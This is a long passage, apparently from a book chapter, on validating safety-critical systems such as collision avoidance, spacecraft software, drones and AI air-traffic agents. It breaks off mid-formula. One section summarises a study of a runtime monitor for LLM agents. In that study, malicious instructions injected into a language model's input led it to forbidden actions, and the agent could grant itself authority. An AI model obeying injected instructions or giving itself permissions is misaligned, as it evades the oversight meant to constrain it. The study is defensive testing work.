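### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers who want to correct a system also need to see how it fails. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. ACAS X replaces TCAS's hand-written rules with a large table of advisories, computed in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small one for each alert.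 In 1.5 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft had the same system, the risk ratio was 0.28% for ACAS X and 0.8% for TCAS. Because failures are so rare, plain sampling would need an enormous number of runs to collect useful examples.

The search treats the simulator as a black box. At each time step it chooses the random seed, the number that determines the simulator's next random events, such as whether an aircraft starts to turn. The simulator returns the probability of that step and reports whether a near mid-air collision has occurred. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Adding their logarithms ranks the paths in the same order, so the search looks for the failure path with the largest

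Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the simulation at time t. A path that ends safely receives a large penalty, but the penalty is smaller if the aircraft came close. Without this gradation, the algorithm would have no way to tell a near failure from an uneventful flight.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. It builds a tree of possible choices and mostly explores branches that have scored well, while still trying some it has seldom visited. With the same computing time on 100 encounters, it found more near mid-air collisions than plain sampling did, and the paths it returned scored better.

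The search found a near mid-air collision in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters analysed. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot who had been told to climb started from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot was already manoeuvring sharply against the advisory and kept doing so during the delay. Fast turns and sudden climbs or descents also caused failures. Almost every failure had several causes, so a designer varying one factor at a time could easily have missed it.

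The search steers each encounter towards a collision, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Some of the failures also reflect the simulator's simplifications. The simulated pilots took no account of the warnings about nearby traffic that ACAS X normally gives well before it issues an advisory, and a warned pilot would be less likely to climb suddenly into another aircraft's path. An engineer therefore has to judge whether each path is realistic before changing the system to prevent it.

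### More runs do not mean more situations

EUROCONTROL used fast-time simulation on a far larger scale to decide whether a later version of ACAS X was acceptable in Europe. *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The new system was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS version 7.1 when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS did slightly better in encounters where both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, and a small test could easily have missed this difference.

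Those 30 billion hours came from a model built on a little over 12 million hours of radar data, so the simulation represents about 2,500 times as much flying as the data. The extra runs reduce random error and produce new combinations of speeds, turns and heights, but they add no information about the kinds of encounter that occur. For example, a kind that happened once in 100 million flight hours would have about an 11% chance of appearing in 12 million hours of data.

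Scenario coverage, the extent to which a set of tests includes the situations that matter, is much harder to measure than the number of runs. The European encounter model that Kuchar describes has 30 randomly chosen parameters. If each parameter could only be high or low, there would be more than a billion combinations, and 500,000 runs could cover at most 0.05% of them. If only pairs of parameters mattered, there would be 1,740 combinations, and the same runs could cover each one many times. The relevant figure depends on how many things have to go wrong together, and the failures that Lee and colleagues found usually combined several.

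Even full coverage of the 30 parameters would miss factors that are not among them. Espindle and colleagues ran their main test of 500,000 encounters with a model that contains only two aircraft at a time, so it could not show whether a pilot who levels off might come into conflict with a third. They studied this by replaying real encounters from the Boston area. Of 518 in which TCAS had issued an "Adjust vertical speed" advisory, only 28 could both be reproduced in the simulation and be affected by the new instruction, and 19 of these had a third aircraft nearby. Version 7.1 caused no advisory against a third aircraft in those 19, but even if they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such conflicts would be about 15%.

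### Scenarios missing from the model

The main objection to the simulation view is that simulation never samples a scenario its model cannot produce. Wrong-way responses were happening in service and were serious enough to justify new software, but a pilot model that can only obey or ignore an advisory would never generate one. Simulations of the alarm-advice tool could have a similar gap. If the simulated operator can only follow or reject the advice, no run will contain an operator who accepts it and then shuts down the wrong pump.

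Experts can write the missing scenarios. Lee and colleagues did this for encounters between three aircraft, which started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre. Their search found cases in which all three aircraft received instructions to fly at the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and with three aircraft the messages can conflict. An encounter model with only two aircraft could not have produced this failure. The ACAS X developers already knew about it, so the result shows that the method can find a real fault but doesn't show that it can find unsuspected ones. Expert-written scenarios can show that a failure is possible, but they can't contribute to a risk ratio until someone estimates how often they occur.

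Incident data supply both the scenario and some idea of its frequency. EUROCONTROL's acceptance criteria for ACAS X include a separate set of encounters like Überlingen, in which one pilot does not follow the advisory. However, these data become available only after crews and passengers have gone through the incident. Rare incidents also give unstable estimates. EUROCONTROL first estimated that the two faults in version 7.0 would together cause a collision in Europe every three years. After it added data from 2009, which contained two events of each kind in 3.4 million flight hours, the estimate became one every 7.5 years. Both figures were far above the tolerable rate, so either one supported the upgrade, but a difference that large might change the decision if the estimates were closer to the tolerable rate.

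Search can find a sequence of events that has never caused an incident and that no expert has thought of, but only if the simulator allows those events. In Lee and colleagues' study, the simulated pilots always complied, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. The search could find failures that depended on what a pilot did during the delay, but not failures caused by a pilot misreading the advisory. Adding misreadings to the simulator would solve this, but someone would first have to think of them and estimate roughly how likely they were.

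Simulation works best where rare combinations can be built from plentiful records of ordinary operation. Air traffic has unusually good records of this kind. A power plant has no equivalent of the 393,077 recorded encounters, so a simulation of the alarm-advice tool would rely much more on the plant's risk assessment and on experts' guesses about which faults occur together. Thousands of runs could still reveal combinations the designers had overlooked, but the resulting failure rate would deserve less trust than a risk ratio for TCAS.

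After simulating 30 billion hours, EUROCONTROL judged ACAS X acceptable for European operations, but recommended monitoring it in service to guard against risks absent from the simulated encounters. Similar monitoring had revealed the wrong-way responses to version 7.0 about three years after that version became mandatory in Europe.

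## The case for testing with the real software

The TCAS simulations ran the actual collision avoidance code. Many other simulations use a model of what the code should do, and many operator studies use a mock-up whose screens follow a script. Supporters of testing with the real software argue that models and mock-ups leave out the faults in the program operators will use. A scripted screen, for example, always shows the right message on time.

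Many such faults arise where programs exchange data. In the alarm-advice tool, a measurement may freeze or a message may arrive late. If the plant sends a pressure of 70 bar and the tool reads the number as pounds per square inch, it will treat the pressure as less than 5 bar and diagnose a large leak. A restart may leave the tool in training mode, showing advice for a stored exercise. If the connection drops, the last recommendation may stay on the screen for an hour. Each of these faults changes what the operator sees or when, so operators may do badly with the real tool even if they would do well with the intended one.

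### From a model to the real hardware

Engineers replace the simulated parts in steps. For the alarm-advice tool, the sequence would look like this:

| Test | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing: a model of the tool's logic runs with a model of the plant | Errors in the intended logic |
| Software-in-the-loop | The tool's code | Programming errors, wrong units, rounding |
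| Processor-in-the-loop | The code and the type of computer it will run on | Slow responses, lack of memory |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The code, the computer and equipment such as sensors and network links | Faults in devices and connections |

*An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes the first replacement. Engineers run the model with floating-point arithmetic, which can represent very small changes, and keep the results as reference values. They then replace the model with executable code that uses fixed-point arithmetic, as the final processor will, and compare the results. Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, so small changes can disappear. For example, code that rounds each change to one decimal place would record a pressure drop of 0.04 bar between readings as zero.

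*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar sequence to software that controls spacecraft. In the processor-in-the-loop test, the flight processor receives simulated measurements and the software chooses an action. The simulator then calculates how the spacecraft moves and sends the next measurements. This shows whether the software runs fast enough on the flight processor and how its decisions affect the simulated spacecraft over time. The hardware-in-the-loop test adds the reaction wheels that turn the spacecraft and the board that controls its orientation. The team took a neural-network controller from simulation to a test in orbit.

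The move to hardware can itself be too large for one step. In *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform* (2025), engineers made the move in three steps and compared the hardware with its model at each one. Replacing everything at once would have made it hard to tell which part had caused any difference in the satellite's behavior.

Hardware tests also check the simulation. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) treats any defect that appears only on hardware as a reason to improve the simulation. It also reports that engineers on the VISORS space mission developed their flight software using simulation, and that the software ran successfully on representative processors at the first attempt.

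### Injecting faults and checking the clock

Tests with normal inputs would miss many of these faults, so engineers create them deliberately, a technique called fault injection. They can do this at software interfaces, such as the driver functions through which a program reads a sensor. *An Approach for Systematic In-the-Loop Simulations for Development and Test* (2016) organises testing around these interfaces, behind which engineers can put either a model or the real device.

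A tester can inject faults at the same point. For the alarm-advice tool, a small program between the simulated plant and the tool could hold back messages, repeat an old reading, change a unit or cut the connection. The tester would then record what the operator's screen shows, when it shows it, and whether it includes a warning that the data are old. Hobbs and colleagues mention that their hardware tests could be extended to include faulty sensors and actuators, but they had not yet tried this. Even a test sequence that ends in orbit may therefore not test how the software responds to broken equipment.

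A delay can do as much damage as a wrong value. Suppose a pump trips and the plant will shut down automatically 30 seconds later unless an operator starts the standby pump. The tool displays the correct advice after two seconds. The operator takes 14 seconds to check it against another instrument and nine to start the pump, finishing with five seconds to spare. If a congested network delays the alarm messages by eight seconds, the operator finishes three seconds too late, even though the advice was correct. If the advice stays on the screen, it may cause harm, because starting the standby pump could be the wrong action once the plant has shut down.

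The tool's log would show nothing unusual, because the tool starts timing when a message arrives. It would record a response time of two seconds in both cases, which meets its specification. Testers need one clock for the plant, the network and the tool to find out that the advice appeared ten seconds after the pump tripped.

Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025), in *AIRHILT*, describe a test environment for aviation with a shared clock of this kind. They built it to test assistants that warn pilots and controllers of conflicts, using radio speech, camera images and aircraft position reports. Every module logs when it starts and finishes. The main measure is

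time to first warning = time the warning becomes audible − time the conflict begins.

In one of their scenarios, the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01. The pilot reads back runway 19, and the controller doesn't notice. The tower later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. Garib and colleagues ran ten trials of each type of runway conflict, varying the visibility and radio noise. On average, the first warning came 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Speech recognition took 5.9 seconds, image analysis 0.4 seconds and producing the spoken warning 0.9 seconds.

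These delays don't simply add up, because some modules work in parallel and a radio call may come before the conflict. Speech recognition is the slowest part, so the assistant may combine a camera image less than half a second old with a radio message from about six seconds earlier. An aircraft moving at 130 knots covers about 400 metres in six seconds.

Whether 7.7 seconds is fast enough depends on how long pilots and controllers need to respond. Garib and colleagues had not yet run controlled studies with either group, and they note that researchers have not properly specified how much delay such a system can tolerate. Their results cover one of six scenario families, and they had not optimised the assistant for speed.

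### Checking the order of events

Some failures depend on the order of events as well as their timing. This is a particular problem with language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Each call may be acceptable on its own even if the sequence breaks a rule.

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) use simulation to test a monitor for autonomous agents that rely on LLMs. One of their simulated agents plans evacuations for a military medical team. It must evacuate urgent casualties within an hour and may share a casualty's record only with the proper authority. The software logs every action as a time-stamped event, with the actor, tool and data. Before an action takes effect, the monitor tries it on a copy of the simulated world and checks locations, past events and the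 content of messages. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it.

The timing checks were easy to get wrong. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same events through an existing checking program, which in the version they used could check order but not elapsed time. It found five of the six violations of the timing and order rules but missed a late evacuation, where every approval was present but too much time had passed. They also warn that one tool call can make several facts true at once. If a monitor treats these as successive steps, its time limits become longer without an error message.

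In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner that did not know the rules broke them 77% of the time without the monitor and never with it. The planner completed all the missions without the monitor but only 85% with it, because the rest had no permitted destination within reach. Kekatos and colleagues also replaced the script with a small language model and inserted malicious instructions into its input. The model reached a forbidden state in six of 12 missions without the monitor and in none of 12 with it, although the 95% interval for the rate with the monitor extends to 24%.

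The faults they found in their own software are more direct evidence for testing the real software than these rates are. Three tools could bypass the relevant check and put a casualty record in a forbidden place. The agent could also grant itself the authority it needed. The rules were correct in both cases, so reviewing them alone would not have revealed these faults.

Randomly generated missions exposed another fault. Two parts of the program looked up the same authority under different names, so the monitor rejected all 33 legitimate requests of one kind. The handwritten tests had missed this because the relevant test never granted any authority. The test software also had defects, some of which could invalidate a run without producing an error. Kekatos and colleagues corrected the faults before reporting their results, but they don't claim to have found them all.

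Under one setting, the monitor refers doubtful actions to a human operator. The experiments included no operators, so they don't show whether people would judge these referrals well.

### Varying what people do

Fuzz testing means running a program with many varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) extends it to the actions of people who fly small drones. The research team's own system uses several drones for tasks such as search and rescue. A pilot normally supervises but can take control with a handheld transmitter. In spring 2023, one of the drones crossed a geofence, a boundary set in software, and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not told the system what to do at the boundary and had set the throttle slightly above neutral.

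HIFuzz has three levels. At the first, a program sends simulated drones the commands a pilot would send. The testers then group similar results and choose cases from each group for people to try. At the second level, trained people fly simulated drones with a real transmitter. The third level uses real drones outdoors. Before any outdoor flight, the testers analyse the hazards and fix the problems they have found.

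Chambers and colleagues started from two incidents in their project's records: the geofence breach and a pilot's failed attempt to take control. They varied the flight mode, throttle position, wind, geofence settings and timing of the pilot's actions, which gave about 160,000 combinations without counting the timing. They ran 700 simulated flights, sorted the results into nine groups and selected 29 cases for the second level. Four reviewers judged 19 of these problematic, after initially disagreeing about 12 of the 29. The selection favoured abnormal flights, so 19 out of 29 is not a failure rate.

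In three of the 29 cases, the pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed at once, as intended, and one flew back to its launch point. In the third case the autopilot resisted the pilot's commands, and the drone crashed. A model of the intended logic would have stopped the motors every time.

Pilots' accounts also explained why they kept setting the throttle wrong. The simulated flights could show only that a wrong position was dangerous. The flight software required the throttle to be fully down before take-off, but pilots then had to move it to neutral in case they had to take over later. They often set it slightly wrong because they were supervising several drones at once during take-off. Chambers and colleagues concluded that a reminder would not be enough, so they changed the software to allow take-off with the throttle in neutral.

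Only two people, both from the research team, flew the second-level tests, and a phone app told them when to perform each action. The tests therefore showed what happened after a mistake, not how often pilots would make it. Chambers and colleagues say this level was less realistic than they had intended because of limitations in the software connecting the transmitter to the simulated flight controller. They plan to add a physical flight controller. They had completed only one or two outdoor tests (they give both figures).

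For months, their drones had also had a take-off fault that occurred in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. A fault that common would have about a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent take-offs, so the simulator probably did not reproduce its cause.

### Checking the simulator and the judges

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, checked their simulator before relying on its results. The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The researchers adapted NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers so that AI agents could take its practical exercises, which use a fictional piece of airspace called Medway. Their simulator had to reproduce these exercises closely, because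 a conflict the instructors had planned might disappear if an aircraft climbed a little too fast.

The researchers took records of exercises that trainees had completed on the college's simulators between November 2024 and June 2025. They gave their own simulator the same starting positions, wind and instructions, then compared the aircraft's paths. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, which are half the required separation between aircraft. The results for the three assessment exercises were:

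| Exercise | Replays | Aircraft within limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

Exercise 3 had the smallest mean horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, so the mean alone would have been a poor check. The researchers examined those aircraft individually to make sure none had created or removed a conflict. They excluded aircraft that never entered Medway or that received types of instruction the agents don't use.

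This check compares one simulator with another. The college's simulator is the right standard for reproducing a training exercise, but matching it doesn't prove that the simulated aircraft behave like real ones. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to trust the Bluebird simulator more generally. They distinguish accuracy, which is how closely the simulator's output matches recorded data, from fidelity, which also depends on whether it includes everything relevant in enough detail. The real radar data are limited too, because positions arrive only every six seconds, during which an airliner at 450 knots travels 0.75 nautical miles. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the simulator is good enough for its intended uses.

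The simulator simplifies radio timing by allowing several instructions at once, while a real frequency carries one at a time. If an agent issued five instructions together and each took four seconds to say, the fifth would start 16 seconds later on a real radio than in the simulator.

Carvell and colleagues also checked how consistently instructors scored the exercises. They mixed replays of trainees with replays of agents, and at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 scenarios of about half an hour. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement in ranking to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64, far higher than for randomly shuffled scores. The instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. Scores still depended partly on individual judgement, so it helps that a separate assessor reviewed the reports from all three exercises before giving the final grades.

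The researchers tested two agents in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes with an optimisation algorithm. The assessor graded them on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring airspace. Hawk failed all four, and Falcon passed only coordination. Hawk's developers then revised it, and in August 2025 it passed everything except safety.

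A program that counted only how often aircraft came too close would have missed safety problems that the assessor found in Hawk. In one set of comments, the assessor found that aircraft had always stayed far enough apart, but listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they give no further ones.

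Instructors assessed the agents in this study, and no controller worked with them. The study therefore shows how well the agents handled a trainee's exercises, but not whether a controller would notice an unsafe instruction from Hawk or be able to take over in time.

### Does passing the tests say anything about use?

Critics rightly object that software can pass every integration test and still confuse its users if the tests only check whether the parts work together. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar criticism of traditional spacecraft testing, which often feeds the software recorded data, so its decisions have no effect on what happens next. If a tester played recorded alarms to the alarm-advice tool, starting the standby pump would not change the alarms that followed.

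Connecting the tool to a plant simulator solves this part of the problem. A script starts the pump, the simulated plant responds, and the tool has to update its advice. But the test still can't show how people would respond, because a script doesn't misread the screen as an operator might.

A failed test can still reveal a lot about use. If the advice appears after the plant has shut down, even a highly skilled crew can't benefit from it. Passing the test supports a weaker conclusion, that the tool gave the operator a fair chance to benefit from its advice in the cases tested.

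The software tests also determine what an operator study needs to include. If crews practise on a mock-up that gives advice after two seconds, but the real tool sometimes takes ten, the results don't show how they would perform with the real tool. Once engineers have measured the delays, they can reproduce them in the operator study, along with any faults they could not remove. An update may change the delays, so the measurements apply only to the version tested. Engineers also can't take them until the code exists, when changing the screens or network may be expensive.

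## The case for building the evidence in stages

Supporters of multi-stage validation want to start testing before the code exists and use the results of each test to plan the next. Each kind of test misses different things, so if separate teams run the simulation, the software tests and the crew studies without sharing results, each team has to guess at things that another team has measured.

For the alarm-advice tool, a simulation might show that the worst outcomes occur when a sensor freezes just before a pump trips. Testers would run that combination on the real code and might find that a wrong diagnosis stays on the screen for 40 seconds. Crews in a simulator would then see the same diagnosis for the same length of time, and their responses would replace the acceptance rate the engineers had first assumed. Working in this order would let the owner use its few crew trials on the situations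 that matter most.

### What counts as multi-stage validation

Engineers had tested control rooms in steps for years without an agreed name for the practice. In its 2019 report, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency proposed a definition with three parts. Validation must consist of a series of activities, each with its own objective, method and result. Each activity must help show whether the system can achieve its intended use. The activities must also fall into stages, so that people can meaningfully compare or combine the results. One large test therefore does not qualify, nor do several tests at the same point in the design or repeats of the same test.

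The Agency illustrates the idea with four stages, which would look like this for the alarm-advice tool:

| Stage | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Does the basic idea suit the work? | Operators talk through a pump trip using printed screens |
| Subsystem | Does each part do its job? | Operators diagnose faults with the real tool and a plant simulator, but few other displays |
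| Integrated system | Does the complete control room support safe operation? | Full crews work through hard scenarios on a full-scope simulator |
| Operation | Does it still do so in daily use? | The owner compares the tool's advice with the faults that engineers later find |

In a whole-system test, skilled crews can hide a design flaw by relying on other displays. This is harder at the subsystem stage, where an operator has few other displays and is more likely to make a mistake that reveals the flaw.

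Early tests can be less strict than later ones. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends matching the rigour of each test to how people will use its result. A team that includes some of the designers may be good enough to test a concept that will change anyway. If no later test will cover the same point, the controls should be tighter.

The final test with full crews is still needed to check things like workload in a demanding scenario and the crew's understanding of the whole plant, but the earlier stages can make it more efficient. Testers can spend less time on parts that have stayed stable and performed well, and more on how the parts work together and whether earlier problems remain.

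Many of these early tests look like the ones designers run, but validators use them to judge the design. They describe problems but generally leave the solutions to the designers, because the validators would otherwise end up judging their own work. The results can still help the designers, which is one of the main reasons to start early.

The Korean APR1400 reactor shows how long such a series can be. Its engineers planned tests of the control room in three stages between 1998 and 2010. The first stage looked for any flaw serious enough to stop the project. Seven further preliminary validations followed, some comparing the new control room with a conventional one. A final validation was to support the operating licence.

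### From pilots' response times to a radar requirement

NASA's work on detect-and-avoid systems for drones shows how results can pass from one test to the next. The pilot of a large drone sits on the ground and can't look out for other aircraft. A detect-and-avoid system tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the pilot in time to stay "well clear" of them, which means outside a defined zone. NASA ran its studies for a committee that was writing minimum requirements for these systems at RTCA, a US aviation standards body. The committee needed to know how long pilots take to respond and how much help the display must give them.

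*Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Fern, 2017) summarises four experiments in which pilots flew a simulated drone from a ground station. The response times below run from the alert to the pilot's final command to the drone.

| Experiment | What the pilots used | Average response time | Encounters that lost well clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic or advanced displays, on the main map or a separate screen | 37.9 s | 44% |
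| 2 | Advanced displays with four levels of help | 14.9 s | 13% |
| 3 | Information alone, or with one of three kinds of suggestion | 24.0 s for corrective alerts, 14.1 s for warnings | 4% |
| 4 | A display that met the draft minimum requirements | About 19 s | About 3% |

In the first experiment, the advanced displays made pilots about eight seconds faster. These displays combined several features, so the second experiment separated the features. Pilots who received a specific recommended manoeuvre had the fewest losses of well clear, but the differences were not statistically significant. The recommendation tool was also linked to the navigation controls, so the advice was not the only difference between the displays.

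The committee then decided that the minimum standard would not require specific recommendations. The third experiment therefore tested displays that suggest a range of options, such as coloured bands marking the headings and altitudes to avoid. Pilots with the best version of the bands had no losses of well clear, compared with 9% for pilots who had information alone, and the draft standard required bands.

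The bands account for only part of the fall in losses from 44% to 4%. Pilots who had information but no guidance lost well clear in 23% of encounters in the second experiment and 9% in the third, so other changes between the experiments must have contributed. Fern also does not state how many pilots took part, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the smaller percentages are.

The response times had a more direct effect on the standard. Pilots took about 15 seconds to respond to a warning, which calls for immediate action. They took about 25 seconds to respond to a corrective alert, which leaves time to agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control, so the conversation added about ten seconds. With 30 seconds for the drone to manoeuvre, the time needed before a loss of well clear is

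10 s + 15 s + 30 s = 55 s.

In the draft standard, corrective alerts come an average of 55 seconds before the predicted loss. The edge of the zone is about 35 seconds from the closest approach, so the radar has to detect the other aircraft about 90 seconds before that approach. At a closing speed of 300 knots, the two aircraft cover 7.5 nautical miles in that time. The ten seconds of radio conversation account for about 0.8 nautical miles of this distance, so a delay measured in tests with people affects how powerful, and therefore how heavy, the radar must be.

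By the Agency's distinction, the first three experiments were mainly design tests, because NASA used them to choose between displays. The fourth was closer to validation because it tested the draft requirements as a whole. Fern concluded that pilots performed consistently with the earlier studies and that the data supported the draft. Judging the results "consistent" was partly a matter of opinion, because the comparison was with past results rather than a fixed threshold.

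In the fourth experiment, performance differed little whether traffic appeared on the main map or on a separate screen. Smith, Rorie and colleagues compared the two displays again in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, with 16 pilots and a version of ACAS X for drones. The pilots found the separate screen more mentally demanding, and 88% preferred the combined display. They also found some of the system's updated headings redundant, because the drone was already turning when they arrived. These opinions don't show that one display is safer, but they reveal extra effort that a count of losses could miss.

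### Smaller drones and a shorter radar range

The first standard required a radar range of at least 6.7 nautical miles, and small drones can't carry a radar that powerful. One solution was to shrink the zone that pilots must avoid, which would allow the same alert times with a shorter range. The original zone extended 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with a time limit of 35 seconds.

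Monk, Rorie and colleagues explain in *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions* that NASA analysts proposed four smaller zones for encounters with aircraft that have no working transponder. The analysts compared the zones in fast-time simulations of a large set of encounters and kept two. Both retained the 450-foot vertical limit. One was a fixed disc with a 2,200-foot radius. The other had a 2,000-foot radius and a 15-second time limit, so it extended further when the aircraft were closing quickly.

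This simulation used the pilots' response times only indirectly. Those response times had helped set the alert times in the first standard, and the analysts looked for a radar range that would preserve those alert times. They found that 3.5 nautical miles was enough for both zones, though the fixed disc gave better alerts.

Monk and colleagues then tested the two zones with 12 active-duty drone pilots, who each faced 16 scripted conflicts without being told which zone was in use. The pilots stayed well clear about equally often with both, so a test that counted only losses of well clear would have shown little difference between the zones. But the first alert came earlier with the fixed disc, an average of 53 seconds before a predicted loss, compared with 46 seconds for the other zone. The difference was almost ten seconds when both aircraft were fast and less than two when both were slow.

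This agreed with the simulation, but the study also showed how the timing affected the pilots' work. Corrective alerts turned into warnings nearly twice as often with the time-based zone. Compared with the earlier studies, pilots with either zone obtained the controller's approval less often and responded to corrective alerts more than five seconds faster. Engineers therefore can't assume that a response time measured with one set of alerts will hold for another.

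NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) summarises a second laboratory study, which used the fixed disc and reduced the radar range further, testing pilots at 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 nautical miles. Most losses of well clear occurred when pilots had less than 25 seconds' warning. The shortest range that guaranteed 25 seconds in the cases tested was 2.5 nautical miles, so the project team recommended it as the minimum and then tested it in flight.

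### Flight Test 6

The flights took place between July and November 2019 with a TigerShark, a drone with a 22-foot wingspan. They first exposed problems with the assumptions behind the earlier studies. The prototype radar could not track other aircraft steadily, and its range was too short. The team had prepared for this with software that received the positions that other aircraft broadcast and hid any that a radar of the chosen range would not have detected. This substitute let the tests continue, but it did not reproduce the noise of a real radar.

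The drone also turned more slowly than expected. The fast-time simulations had assumed a turn rate of seven degrees per second, and the laboratory studies had let the simulated drone reach its turn rate instantly. The real drone took four to six seconds to reach its maximum rate and averaged about 5.6 degrees per second. At that average, a 90-degree turn would take about 16 seconds instead of the assumed 13, even without the slow start.

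In one part of the test, a NASA pilot flew scripted encounters, waiting eight seconds after a corrective alert or three after a warning before turning. The pilot had to choose a heading within 15 degrees of the edge of the coloured bands. Excluding encounters with technical problems or turns made too late, the first manoeuvre resolved the conflict in 13 of 18 encounters with a radar range of 3.5 nautical miles, 16 of 29 with 2.5, and 7 of 13 with 2. These samples are too small to show that the longer range was better. The main causes of failure were the pilot's decisions and changes in the other aircraft's velocity, and turns that left a larger margin worked better.

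The closest comparison with the laboratory came from seven military drone pilots who had not taken part in NASA's earlier studies. Each faced six encounters with real aircraft, making 42 in all. The drone flew over the Edwards area of California, but the pilots' screens showed it in the airspace around Oakland, as in the laboratory. They heard controllers and saw simulated traffic there, so the real aircraft appeared among many simulated ones. The pilots could respond as they thought best, and their training had encouraged them to leave extra room for the wind.

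None of the 42 encounters ended in a loss of well clear. If they had all been independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%, but the evidence is weaker than that because seven pilots had six encounters each. The table compares the flight results with the laboratory results for aircraft that only the simulated radar could detect.

| Measure | Laboratory | Flight |
|---|---|---|
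| Average time to first command after a corrective alert | 9.4 s | 13.3 s |
| Average time to first command after a warning | 7.1 s | 8.0 s |
| Manoeuvres approved by the controller, after a corrective alert | 36% | 70% |
| Average turn to avoid a fast aircraft | 90° | 128° |
| Other aircraft left the radar's view to the side before the conflict was over | 25% | 41% |
| Losses of well clear | 1 | 0 |

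The slower responses do not necessarily mean that pilots performed worse in the air, because real flight was not the only change from the laboratory. The drone flew more slowly, so corrective alerts lasted longer before turning into warnings, and the pilots had more time to ask for approval. More pilots were also sharing the radio frequency.

The wider turns are more worrying because the simulated radar covered only 110 degrees to either side. In 26 of the 27 encounters analysed, the other aircraft left the radar's view as the drone turned away, and in 59% of the encounters it was out of view at the closest approach. Radar information on it was missing for at least 13 seconds, and in one case for 87. No pilot turned back too early, but doing so had caused the single loss in the laboratory.

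The pilots stayed clear every time with a range of 2.5 nautical miles, but they wanted at least 3. Their concerns included fast-closing aircraft, the time needed to talk to controllers, and the difficulty of staying alert for long periods. One pilot's accidental button click delayed a response, and the aircraft passed 2,577 feet apart, only 377 feet outside the zone.

NASA's flights therefore support the laboratory's finding that pilots can stay clear at this range, provided that a drone's radar works as well as the substitute. They also show why the last stage is needed, since the laboratory tests understated how far pilots would turn and how often they would lose sight of the aircraft they were avoiding.

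### Does monitoring count as validation?

The fourth stage in the Agency's example takes place after the system enters service, and some expert reviewers of the draft objected to calling it validation. They argued that validation supports a decision by the regulator or owner about whether, and under what conditions, a system may operate, and that if validation continues for the life of the plant, nobody can say when the system has been validated.

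The authors kept the monitoring stage because it can cover conditions that are hard to create in a simulator, such as long periods of operation and operators with years of experience on the system. It can also show whether the assumptions behind earlier tests still hold after the design or working practices change. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends using several sources, such as interviews and performance trends, and covering procedures, training and shift handovers as well as displays. The reviewers generally agreed that this was achievable and could be useful.

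The disagreement over whether monitoring is another stage of validation is partly about wording, but the wording can affect what an owner does. An owner who thinks of monitoring this way may be tempted to start operating with a gap in the evidence and promise to fill it later. The history of TCAS supports both sides, because monitoring revealed wrong-way responses that simulation had missed, but only after passengers had been exposed to them.

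It seems best to treat the decision to start operating as a separate one, and to state beforehand which findings would reopen it. For the alarm-advice tool, the owner could record every recommendation and later compare it with the actual fault. If more than one in 50 were wrong, for example, the owner would have to repeat the crew tests.

### Human review of AI agents

The staged approach is also relevant to AI agents. Developers often respond to worries about an agent's errors by having a person approve its work. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for drug development that treats this approval as a safety control that itself needs testing.

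They first rate the agent's risk as if nobody were checking it:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

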